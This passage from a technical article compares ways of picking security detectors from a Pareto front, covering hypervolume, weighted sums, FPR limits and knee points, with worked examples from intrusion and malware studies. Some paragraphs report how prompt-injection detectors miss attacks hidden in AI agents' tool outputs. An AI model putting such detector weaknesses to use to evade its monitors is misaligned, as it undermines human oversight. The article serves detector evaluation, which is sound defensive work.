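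But the builder can still choose the wrong objectives. Suppose she optimises accuracy, FPR and latency when attacks are so rare that flagging nothing is the most accurate option. A program that flags nothing also has no false alarms and no delay, so it dominates A, B and C and becomes the only member of the front, even though it detects no attacks.

### Hypervolume

Comparing two searches is harder when each returns a set of detectors. Many papers use hypervolume, which *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) defines as the volume of the objective space that a front dominates, measured from a reference point. With two objectives, this volume is an area.

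Take miss rate and FPR in percent, and put the reference point at 10% and 5%, so that a detector worse than either limit counts for nothing. The area that A, C and B dominate has three parts:

- For miss rates from 1.0% to 3.4%, only A qualifies, which gives 2.4 × (5 − 3.0) = 4.80.
- From 3.4% to 6.0%, C has the lowest FPR, which gives 2.6 × (5 − 1.8) = 8.32.
- From 6.0% to 10%, B has the lowest FPR, which gives 4.0 × (5 − 0.2) = 19.20.

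The hypervolume is 32.32, out of a possible 50.

Suppose one search found only A and C, and another found only B and C. With the reference point at a 10% miss rate, their hypervolumes are 25.92 and 27.52, so the second search looks better. At 7%, they are 16.32 and 13.12, so the first looks better. The two tie at 9%. Reporting hypervolume therefore requires choosing a miss rate beyond which results no longer count.

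Converting percentages to fractions multiplies every area by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but switching to a logarithmic scale does. With the 7% reference point and the logarithm of FPR, the second search leads again, by 2.55 to 2.13.

Hypervolume can also guide a search. Cheng and colleagues evaluated about 50,000 candidates in each run, which is impractical when each evaluation takes hours. Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to predict each objective for untried settings and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, then tests the setting with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. In the example, a setting with a predicted miss rate of 4.5% and FPR of 1.0% would add 1.2 units of area between C and B, while F would add 0.6 between A and C. The search would try the first setting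 unless its prediction were much less certain. Another version picks random weights before each test and tries to improve a Chebyshev score with those weights, so it covers the whole front over many tests.

### What the security studies compared

To show that Pareto search finds better detectors than a weighted sum, a study should run both with the same classifier and the same number of evaluations, and try several sets of weights for the sum. None of the four security studies below did this.

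Cheng and colleagues searched for sets of network features with three objectives: few features, high accuracy and a high detection rate. Khammassi and Krichen's NSGA-II search used only the first two. The table gives the results for decision trees on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of KDD'99. Results for the three evolutionary searches are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Features kept | Accuracy | Detection rate |
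|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II, three objectives | 4.7 | 86.86% | 82.71% |
| NSGA-II, two objectives | 8.0 | 84.25% | 76.09% |
| Genetic algorithm, accuracy only | 26.2 | 80.38% | 67.95% |
| All features | 41 | 78.22% | 64.07% |

The single-score baseline used the same operators, population size and number of generations, but its score was accuracy alone. It was still less accurate on the test set than both Pareto searches. This suggests that its 26 features overfitted the validation data used for the search, and that smaller sets generalised better. A weighted sum with a term for the number of features would also have favoured small sets, but Cheng and colleagues did not run one.

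They also report each method's most accurate solution on the test set. The genetic algorithm returns one solution per run, while NSGA-II can return up to 100, and the best of many tested solutions will look better partly by luck. Choosing this way also puts all the weight on accuracy, although NSGA-II searches without weights. Comparing the complete sets of solutions is more convincing. In the plots for decision trees on NSL-KDD, every solution from the other methods was dominated by at least one three-objective solution, although this comparison also used test data.

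The gains were much smaller on UNSW-NB15, where the main benefit was a smaller detector. With a random forest, the three-objective search kept 11.5 of the 42 features and reached 87.65% accuracy and a 97.66% detection rate, compared with 87.55% and 97.54% using every feature.

Yang and Shami (2025), in *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity*, built an intrusion detector with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is a candidate, here a model with its settings, and moves towards the best position it has found and the best the swarm has found. In the multi-objective version, an archive of non-dominated candidates guides the swarm. Yang and Shami chose particle swarm optimisation over Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian processes partly because the latter is effective only with continuous variables.

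The search chose between XGBoost and LightGBM, which both build trees one after another, and optimised F1 score, average confidence and running time. On a sample of CIC-IDS-2017 with 5,360 test flows, the tuned XGBoost made 12 errors (99.776% accuracy), against 15 (99.720%) for XGBoost without the new pipeline. On IoTID20, a data set of smart-home traffic, there were 43 errors instead of 52, out of 6,258.

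The closest thing to a single-score baseline was their own earlier system, which mainly optimised F1. It also made 15 and 52 errors. The new XGBoost was about ten times as fast on CIC-IDS-2017 and a seventh of the size. That is an advantage on small devices, but the earlier system combined several models and was not optimised for speed. Optimising a single score with a latency term might have produced a fast model too.

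Yang and Shami's design also gives the three objectives equal weights by default, although dominance uses none, and they don't state the rule that picks the final model. They pass latency through a sigmoid function, which maps any positive number to between 0.5 and 1. On the published test results for CIC-IDS-2017, a rule that adds F1 and confidence and subtracts the transformed latency would pick LightGBM if latency is in milliseconds and XGBoost if it is in microseconds.

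Sudha and Ganesh (2026), in *A Crowding Distance-Driven Adaptive Genetic Algorithm with Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, follow the steps of NSGA-II with accuracy, FPR and miss rate as objectives. They raise the mutation rate from 1% to as much as 30% when the candidates become too similar. On NSL-KDD they report 97.4% accuracy, a 2.1% FPR and a 3.8% miss rate. The four rival methods reached 92.5% to 94.1% accuracy.

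Those rivals combine other searches with classifiers such as support vector machines, random forests and neural networks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the Pareto search from that of the classifier. The numbers are also hard to trust. A detector's overall error rate is an average of its FPR and miss rate, so it must lie between them, but for one rival the paper reports an FPR of 5.3%, a miss rate of 6.9% and an error rate of 7.5%. In another table, the new method's test accuracy on the same data set is 96.4%. In the paper's worked example, three candidates share the first layer, but one of them dominates the other two.

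The Pareto search in *MCO-IDM* (Wang, 2026) relies on a weighted sum of the number of features, accuracy and FPR. The method imitates butterflies that follow a scent, and the weighted sum helps determine the scent's strength. The algorithm stores non-dominated candidates in an archive and picks a "compromise solution" from it at the end. The weights are meant to emphasise accuracy later in the search, but the published formula adds the same amount to every weight, which only makes them more equal. F1 fell from 96.8% to 92.3% when Wang removed the multi-objective part, but the paper doesn't describe what replaced it.

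These studies give little reason to expect a Pareto search to find more accurate detectors than a well-tuned weighted sum. The better argument for a Pareto search is that one run produces many trade-offs. Steps of 0.1 give 66 weightings of three objectives, so a weighted search that split the same 50,000 evaluations among them would have only about 760 for each. But a builder who already knows how much of one objective she would trade for another can use all 50,000 on the weighting that reflects this.

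### A search that works well with one number

Some searches are too expensive to maintain a large population. Melo, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling*, describe SESAA, a system in which a language model writes and repairs rules that find security bugs in source code. A second language model, the critic, judges whether each finding is real and points out bugs the rules may have missed. SESAA never sees the correct answers. It keeps the set of rules with the highest fitness so far, where

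fitness = min(1, √(precision × coverage) · (1 + a))

Precision is the share of findings the critic judges correct, averaged over groups of similar findings. Coverage is the share of the critic's suspected misses that the rules now catch. The bonus, *a*, rises to at most 0.05 over the first ten findings.

The square root of the product is a geometric mean, which avoids two problems of the weighted sum. First, a very low value on one measure pulls the whole score down. A precision of 0.9 with a coverage of 0.3 scores 0.52, which is lower than the score for 0.55 on both, whereas a plain average would rank the uneven pair higher, at 0.60 to 0.55. Second, scaling either measure by a constant leaves the order unchanged, as long as no score reaches the cap of 1. This helps here because the critic underrated precision by 0.19 on average, and an error in the same proportion for every set of rules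 would not change their ranking. The formula still sets a fixed trade-off, since a 1% relative gain in precision offsets a 1% relative loss in coverage.

On a benchmark of 1,230 Python test cases, eight runs had a mean F1 of 0.742. The best rival was CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, which scored 0.70 after tuning with the correct answers. Six of the eight runs scored higher, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.671 to 0.812, includes CodeQL's score.

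Melo and colleagues did not try a Pareto search. Each run costs hundreds of dollars, so a population of 100 over 500 generations would be unaffordable. The score also seems to explain only part of the result. Five runs without the critic averaged an F1 of 0.713, with lower precision (0.642, against 0.780 with the critic) and higher recall (0.825, against 0.734). The difference in F1 was not statistically significant. The critic mostly moved the rules along the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

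### Training one model is a different problem

The best evidence for weighted sums comes from multi-task learning, in which one neural network learns several tasks at once. The simplest method trains the network to reduce the sum of its losses, which measure its error on each task. Researchers have proposed many alternatives because the tasks' gradients, the directions in which the losses change fastest, can conflict.

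PCGrad, for example, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. Suppose two tasks have the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), and a small step against it improves the second task but leaves the first essentially unchanged. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.5, 1.5), and a small step against this new sum improves both tasks. Another method, MGDA, looks for a step that improves every task at once.

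*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several such methods with a plain sum in which every task has a weight of 1. Once the sum had standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping the training early, no method consistently beat it. On Multi-MNIST, where a network recognises two digits in one image, the confidence intervals overlapped over ten runs, and the plain sum was among the fastest methods. Most of the alternatives need a separate gradient for each task, so their memory use grows with the number of tasks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the alternatives help mainly by reducing overfitting, which other techniques can do with less computation.

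The same year, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, based on large experiments on language and vision tasks. According to Kurin and colleagues, Xin's group matched the special methods by tuning the weights of the sum. Papers on newer methods still report gains. *Quantifying Task Priority for Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) describes a method that did better than earlier ones on most tasks and data sets. Such a result counters the criticism only if the weighted sum in the comparison was tuned as carefully as the new method.

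Part of the explanation may be that the tasks hardly conflict. Akhter and colleagues re-examined the use of MGDA for digit recognition and found that the network's design removed most of the conflict, so a single solution could be best for several tasks. They conclude that multi-objective methods help only when the objectives really conflict.

Detection and latency usually conflict, and so do misses and false alarms once a model is trained and only its threshold can change. The studies of multi-task learning therefore support using a weighted sum to train a detector, say on several kinds of attack, but not to choose between A and B. Tuning the loss weights doesn't remove the need to choose, because it produces one trained model per setting.

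Pareto searches like NSGA-II also can't easily replace gradients in training. Akhter and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms scale poorly to problems with many variables and that the computation they need usually limits them to small networks. These searches are better suited to choosing features, settings or designs, with each candidate trained in the ordinary way as part of its evaluation.

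### Too many objectives

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of objectives grows. If two candidates have unrelated random values on m objectives, the chance that the first beats the second on all of them is 1 in 2^m, which is 1 in 8 for three objectives and 1 in 1,024 for ten. The table gives the expected number of non-dominated candidates among 100 random ones.

| Objectives | Non-dominated candidates out of 100 |
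|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

When objectives conflict, the first layer is even larger. With 94 candidates in it, the sorting hardly distinguishes good candidates from bad, and NSGA-II relies on crowding distance, which favors candidates that differ from the others. A detector with a very high miss rate and slightly lower latency than the others would survive.

Two later algorithms address this. NSGA-III spreads the survivors along a set of reference directions, and MOEA/D splits the problem into many single-score problems with different weights and solves them together. Neither improved results for Cheng and colleagues, who had only three objectives. For decision trees on NSL-KDD, NSGA-II reached an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 84.69% for NSGA-III and 85.15% for MOEA/D. It is often simpler to drop redundant objectives, such as specificity when FPR is already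 included.

### Lucky candidates on the front

A Pareto search also collects candidates that were lucky in testing. If a detector has a true FPR of 2.0%, its measured FPR on 1,000 harmless items has a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points. Among 100 detectors with that true rate, the luckiest would typically show an FPR of about 1%. NSGA-II would keep it, and since the algorithm normally doesn't measure survivors again, it could stay on the front until the search ends.

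A candidate can reach the Pareto front through a lucky measurement on any one objective, so the front can contain many lucky candidates. A weighted search can also pick a lucky candidate, but it returns only one, and the luck has to raise its total score. Lucky latency measurements are less of a problem if the builder can easily time the detector again.

Feurer and colleagues measured how much a Pareto front can worsen on new data. They tuned a random forest to predict credit risk, with precision and recall as objectives, and used separate data for training, validation and testing. Some settings on the validation front were dominated on the test set. They therefore computed two hypervolumes from the test results, an optimistic one that assumes the user picks settings that remained undominated, and a pessimistic one that assumes she picks those that didn't.

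| Settings tried | Validation | Test, optimistic | Test, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

A longer search found a front that looked better on validation data but was riskier to choose from. The validation hypervolume rose with every increase in the number of settings. But between 200 and 500 settings, the pessimistic test value fell by about 6%, and the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic test values grew to 10% of the optimistic one.

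Feurer and colleagues reject testing every setting and discarding those that are dominated on the test data. They argue that this overstates the quality of what users receive, because users must choose a setting before seeing any test results. It also rewards a search for returning as many candidates as possible. The highest-test-accuracy rule that Cheng and colleagues used has the same flaw. A builder can avoid this by choosing one detector from the front using validation data, then using the test data only once, to measure that detector.

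## Once there is a Pareto front, how is one detector chosen?

A Pareto front narrows the choice, but someone still has to decide whether catching more attacks justifies more false alarms and delay. Every rule for picking one detector from a front contains that judgement in some form. With a front, the builder can make the judgement after seeing which trade-offs are available. Moving from detector B to C catches 26 more of every 1,000 attacks, flags 16 more of every 1,000 harmless items and adds 21 ms. Moving from C to A catches another 24 attacks, flags another 12 harmless items and adds 14 ms. She can judge those two steps without knowing what a point of accuracy is worth in general.

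### Limits on all objectives but one

The constraint method optimises one objective and keeps the others within fixed limits. Suppose the builder wants the most accurate detector with an FPR of at most 2% and a latency of at most 30 ms. A exceeds both limits. B and C meet them, and C is more accurate (97.4% against 96.9%), so the method selects C, which no weighted sum can select.

With suitable limits, the method can select any detector on the front. If the builder sets the limits to that detector's own false-positive rate and latency, no other detector that meets them can have higher accuracy, because it would dominate the first. If detectors tie on accuracy, she has to compare them on false-positive rate and latency, or she may choose a dominated one.

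The method assumes that nothing can make up for exceeding a limit, and that doing better than a limit has no value. The builder can check whether changing her limits changes the choice, as she can with weights. She chooses C for any FPR limit of at least 1.8% and any latency limit of at least 26 ms, unless the limits also allow A, which needs at least 3.0% and 40 ms. If either limit is too tight for C, she chooses B.

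Accuracy is a poor objective to maximise here. When attacks are rare, B is more accurate than C, so maximising accuracy under the same limits would select B. Minimising the miss rate selects C at any base rate, and the FPR limit already controls false alarms.

### Putting the objectives in order

A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives by importance, picks the best candidate on the first and uses the next one only to break ties. It selects A if accuracy comes first and B if FPR or latency does. No order selects C, because C is not the best on any objective.

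This assumes that the smallest gain on the first objective outweighs any loss on the others. A detector with 98.1% accuracy and a latency of ten seconds would beat A. Exact ties are rare among measured values, so the lower-ranked objectives usually have no effect.

A common fix is to treat candidates close to the best as tied. If the builder accepts anything within 0.7 points of the highest accuracy, A and C tie, and the builder chooses C for its lower FPR. But the cut-off then depends on the best candidate. If the ten-second detector, which nobody would deploy, were added with an accuracy of 98.2%, the cut-off would rise from 97.3% to 97.5% and exclude C.

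### Goal programming

In goal programming, which Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson first used in 1955, the builder sets a target for each objective and minimises the shortfalls. For example, she might set targets of a 2% miss rate, a 1% FPR and a 30 ms latency, then divide each shortfall by its target to remove the units.

| Detector | Miss-rate shortfall | FPR shortfall | Latency shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
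| A | 0 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.50 |

C has the lowest total. Unlike the constraint method, this rule always returns a detector, even if none meets every target. It still needs exchange rates, which here come from the targets. If the builder tightens the FPR target to 0.5%, each extra point of FPR counts twice as much, C's total rises to 3.30, and B has the lowest total instead.

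Loose targets can also leave a dominated candidate tied with the one that dominates it. With a miss-rate target of 4% and an FPR target of 2%, C and its slightly worse copy E both have a total of zero, although C dominates E. The builder should remove dominated candidates first.

### Knee points

Some rules try to choose a detector based on the shape of the front. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) describes a knee as a point where a small improvement on any objective causes a large deterioration on at least one other. To find it, we calculate for each candidate the largest gain on one objective per unit lost on another that switching to any other candidate could bring. The knee is the candidate with the smallest such ratio.

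If the builder compares only the miss rate and FPR, both in percentage points, the largest ratios are 0.56 for A, 1.79 for B and 2.00 for C, so A is the knee. If she records false positives per 1,000 items and leaves misses in percent, the largest ratios become 5.6, 0.18 and 6.2, and B is the knee. If she divides each objective by its range, A and B tie.

Another definition takes the knee to be the point farthest from a straight line between the two ends of the front. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses this definition after normalising the front. Changing units doesn't affect which point is chosen, because stretching an axis multiplies every candidate's distance from the line by the same factor. However, the choice does depend on where the ends are. On the earlier front where FPR and miss rate multiply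 to 1, the knee is at an FPR of 1% if the search covers FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, and at 0.5% if it stops at 2.5%. On logarithmic axes, that front is a straight line and has no knee.

The distance rule also amounts to a weighted sum. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the plane through the extremes determines the weights. With two objectives on min-max scales, the weights are 0.5 each. Applied properly, the rule therefore can't select a detector in a dent, such as C. A program that ignores which side of the line a point is on would still pick C, because A and B are on the line and C is slightly off it, on the wrong side.

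A front can also have several knees, and *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (2020) notes that most methods for finding them have a parameter that depends on the front's shape. A knee is a reasonable place to start looking, but its position depends on which detectors are available and may be unrelated to how much damage a missed attack does.

### Learning from choices

In interactive methods, the builder compares options and the method infers her preferences from her answers. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes an early one, the Zionts–Wallenius method of 1976, which uses pairwise judgements to infer weights for a weighted sum and then generates better options. In reference-point methods, she instead names the levels she hopes to reach, which are often easier to interpret than weights.

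The form of the inferred score limits which preferences it can represent. If the builder prefers C to both A and B, no weighted sum of error rates fits, because preferring C to A means that one point of FPR is worth more than 2.0 points of misses, and preferring C to B means that it is worth less than 1.6. A method that assumes a weighted sum would have to treat one of these preferences as a mistake. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) instead learns the weights of a Chebyshev score, which can represent a preference for C. It learns them while exploring the front, which avoids computing many options that the builder would never choose.

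*Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (2023) addresses learning algorithms that return a whole Pareto front of models. The user compares pairs of fronts, and the method learns a score from her answers, then searches for hyperparameter settings that raise it. She doesn't have to choose between hypervolume and other measures of a front's quality. Methods like this need someone available to make the comparisons, and they assume that the answers are reasonably consistent.

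### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Security researchers often use the constraint method with a limit on FPR. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of harmless items, typically 1% or 0.1%, scores above it, and then report the share of attacks caught.

The share of attacks a detector catches can vary considerably with the threshold and the test data. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a small detector of prompt injections. At the default threshold, it caught 22.8% of attacks with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 2.9%. When the FPR was limited to at most 1%, it caught 12.8%. Its makers had reported 71% at a 1% FPR on their own data.

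Fixing the FPR lets detectors be compared on one data set, but their ranking can change on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors at an FPR of 1%. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where the attacks are hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools. Its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs caught 37.7% on BIPIA and 82.2% on AgentDojo. A builder who used BIPIA to choose between these two detectors for an agent would therefore pick PIGuard, which missed nearly all the AgentDojo attacks.

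Some detectors' thresholds can't be adjusted freely. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors of Windows malware and set the threshold at an FPR of 1% wherever possible. It did not adjust the "certifiable" models, which guarantee that small changes to a file can't alter the verdict, because moving the threshold might invalidate the guarantee. Those models kept whatever FPR they had, and the comparison relied on F1 to account for the difference. *EXE-Bench* then combined F1 with three other measures into one score, so the FPR limit replaced only part of the weighting.

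It also matters whether an FPR is measured per document or per window, because some detectors split a document into overlapping windows and flag it if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a 1% FPR per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. The calculation treats the windows as independent, so the real figure may be lower. Under the same assumption, a 1% FPR for the whole document requires about 0.0025% per window.

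### From analysts' hours to a limit

An operator can derive the limit from the work her team can do. Suppose ten analysts each spend five hours a day on alerts, and an alert takes six minutes. They can read 500 alerts a day. If the system receives 100,000 harmless items and 100 attacks a day, and the detector catches nearly all the attacks, about 400 alerts are left for false alarms:

FPR limit = (alerts the team can read − attacks caught) / harmless items = 400 / 100,000 = 0.4%

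B's 200 false alarms and 94 real ones fit within the team's budget of 50 hours a day. C's 1,800 false alarms alone would take 180 hours. The 2% limit in the earlier example would suit a system that handles most alerts automatically, but not one where analysts read them all.

The operator shouldn't discard A and C yet, because each is a trained model evaluated at only one threshold. She should raise their thresholds until each flags 0.4% of harmless items, then compare the miss rates again. She also has to recalculate the limit as traffic grows. If harmless items and attacks both double, the limit falls to 0.15%, and B no longer meets it.

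### An accuracy floor in MLDAS

Benlloch, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *MLDAS*, use limits to change models while a detector is running. Their system looks for floods of malicious traffic on a software-defined network, where a central controller sets the rules for the network switches. It discards any model whose prediction error exceeds a cap and picks the remaining model that predicts fastest. It repeats the selection every 200 flows, or sooner if the current model's recent accuracy falls below 98%. To avoid constant changes, it keeps a model for at least 600 flows and replaces it only for an improvement of at least 5%.

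A decision tree classifier and a random forest both exceeded 99.99% accuracy on the test data. The tree took 0.12 seconds to classify the whole test set and the forest 0.68 seconds, so the system chose the tree. The tree was also the fastest of all four candidates, so the system would have chosen it even without the accuracy floor. The floor mattered later, during intense floods, when the tree's recall fell below 95% and the system switched to the forest, which kept recall above 98%. The forest was in use for about 10–15% of the evaluation windows.

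The accuracy floor is questionable. Benlloch and colleagues also report an FPR of 8% for the tree. Even if only a third of the test traffic was legitimate, false alarms alone would lower accuracy to about 97.3%, which is below the floor and far below the reported 99.99%. The two results therefore can't come from the same test. On a live network where fewer than 2% of flows are attacks, a model that flags nothing would pass a 98% accuracy floor. A floor on recall and a cap on FPR would prevent that.

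### Where limits go wrong

A limit can accept one detector and reject another that is nearly identical. C flagged 18 of 1,000 harmless items, and the 2% limit allows 20. If C's true FPR is 1.8%, it would exceed the limit in about one in four new samples of 1,000 items, and the choice would then move to B. AV-Comparatives' award grid has the same weakness.

Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard FPR cut-offs for the Gemini misuse classifiers, but found them too confusing because of the discontinuities. In their published results, the 20-head probe flagged about 8 of 812 long ordinary prompts and the 10-head version about 10, so a 1% limit would accept the first and reject the second, although the second had the better weighted error. Their weighted average changes gradually as false alarms increase, but it barely penalised the plain attention probe's failure on long prompts. A penalty that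 starts at the limit and grows with the excess, like the one for latency above a target, is a compromise between a hard cut-off and a weighted average.

Limits can also leave no usable candidate. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested four detectors on a deliberately difficult mixture of prompt injections and harmless text:

| Detector | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | 95th-percentile latency |
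|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.9% | 76 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 1.2% | 70 ms |
| Jev | 12.5% | 302 ms |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 8.4% | 6,604 ms |

With limits of 1% on FPR and 100 ms on latency, the constraint method selects the larger Prompt Guard 2. But this detector is barely better than chance, since flagging 1% of all items at random would catch 1% of attacks. (On AgentDojo, Liu found that the same model caught 69.4% of attacks at the same FPR.) The builder also needs a minimum detection rate, which leaves no candidate.

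Lan and colleagues also tried sending uncertain cases to the GPT-5.5 judge. To miss at most 1% of attacks, the system had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the judge, which raised the mean latency to at least 3.7 seconds and the FPR to at least 40%. When no detector meets every requirement, the builder has to relax a requirement or find a better detector. A weighted sum would have selected a detector anyway, without showing that none met the requirements.

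A threshold that meets an FPR limit on validation data may not meet it in use. *PVDetector* (2026) sets thresholds for an FPR of at most 1% using 100 harmless queries. The lowest threshold that meets this limit wrongly flags one of them, and it would flag about 2% of new harmless queries from the same source on average. The chance that its true FPR is above 1% is about 74%.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines a stricter rule used in some provenance-based intrusion detectors, which model how processes, files and network connections on a computer interact. These detectors raise an alert when a score exceeds the highest score in the harmless validation data. If validation and live data come from the same distribution, a harmless item exceeds the highest of N validation scores with probability 1/(N + 1). A million harmless items would produce about 100 false alarms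 with 10,000 validation items and about 1,000 false alarms with 1,000 validation items. The amount of validation data therefore determines the false-alarm rate, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

Moon and colleagues tested this by reducing the validation data for one trained model while keeping the model and its test scores fixed. The median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464. On another computer, most of a model's false positives came from network connections that did not appear in its training data. More validation data of the same kind would not necessarily fix that. Each experiment used a single model, so the results show that the problem can be large but not how common it is.

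A cap on the number of alerts keeps the workload steady, but it can hide attacks. Moon and colleagues replayed one detector's scores in time order with a cap of ten alerts. Earlier alerts filled the queue before the two alerts on the attack arrived, so the system discarded both. Raising the cap recovered them. On a different computer, a cap of ten kept alerts for both attack campaigns, but a cap of five missed both.

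### What to disclose

Readers can check the choice of detector, or make a different one, only if the builder publishes the measurements behind it. These should include the error counts, the unit counted and how the test labelled each item. Moon and colleagues found that one detector, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision of 0.938, although only 7 of its 994 alarms were on items labelled as attacks. The scoring method had also given credit for items close to an attack.

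Reported error rates should come with the test set's base rate of malware and with results at a realistic base rate. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage with Semantic Consistency Checks* (2026) uses a test set that is half malware, but its protocol also requires results at a range of ratios, including 1 malicious file to 55 harmless ones. At that ratio, an FPR of 1% produces 0.55 false alarms for every malicious file.

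Latency figures should come with the hardware, load, batch size and percentile, and should cover the full time taken to reach a verdict. The MLDAS controller checks for new flows once a second, so the total delay was about 1.2 seconds, and the half-second difference between its two models matters less than it would if prediction were the only delay.

The builder should state the selection rule, including its limits, targets or weights, and when she fixed it. Moon and colleagues found that the code of four out of nine released provenance-based detectors used the test labels to select a model or threshold. Removing this kind of selection from four configurations lowered the average ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.16 to 0.33. The malware triage protocol avoids this problem by setting the threshold on data from the last weeks of the training period, before the test files appeared.

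A full disclosure for detector C could fit in a few lines. C missed 34 of 1,000 attacks and flagged 18 of 1,000 harmless items. Its median latency was 26 ms, measured on single items on a named machine. Before running the test, the team set a maximum FPR of 2% and a maximum median latency of 30 ms. They chose C because it had the fewest misses among the detectors that met both limits.
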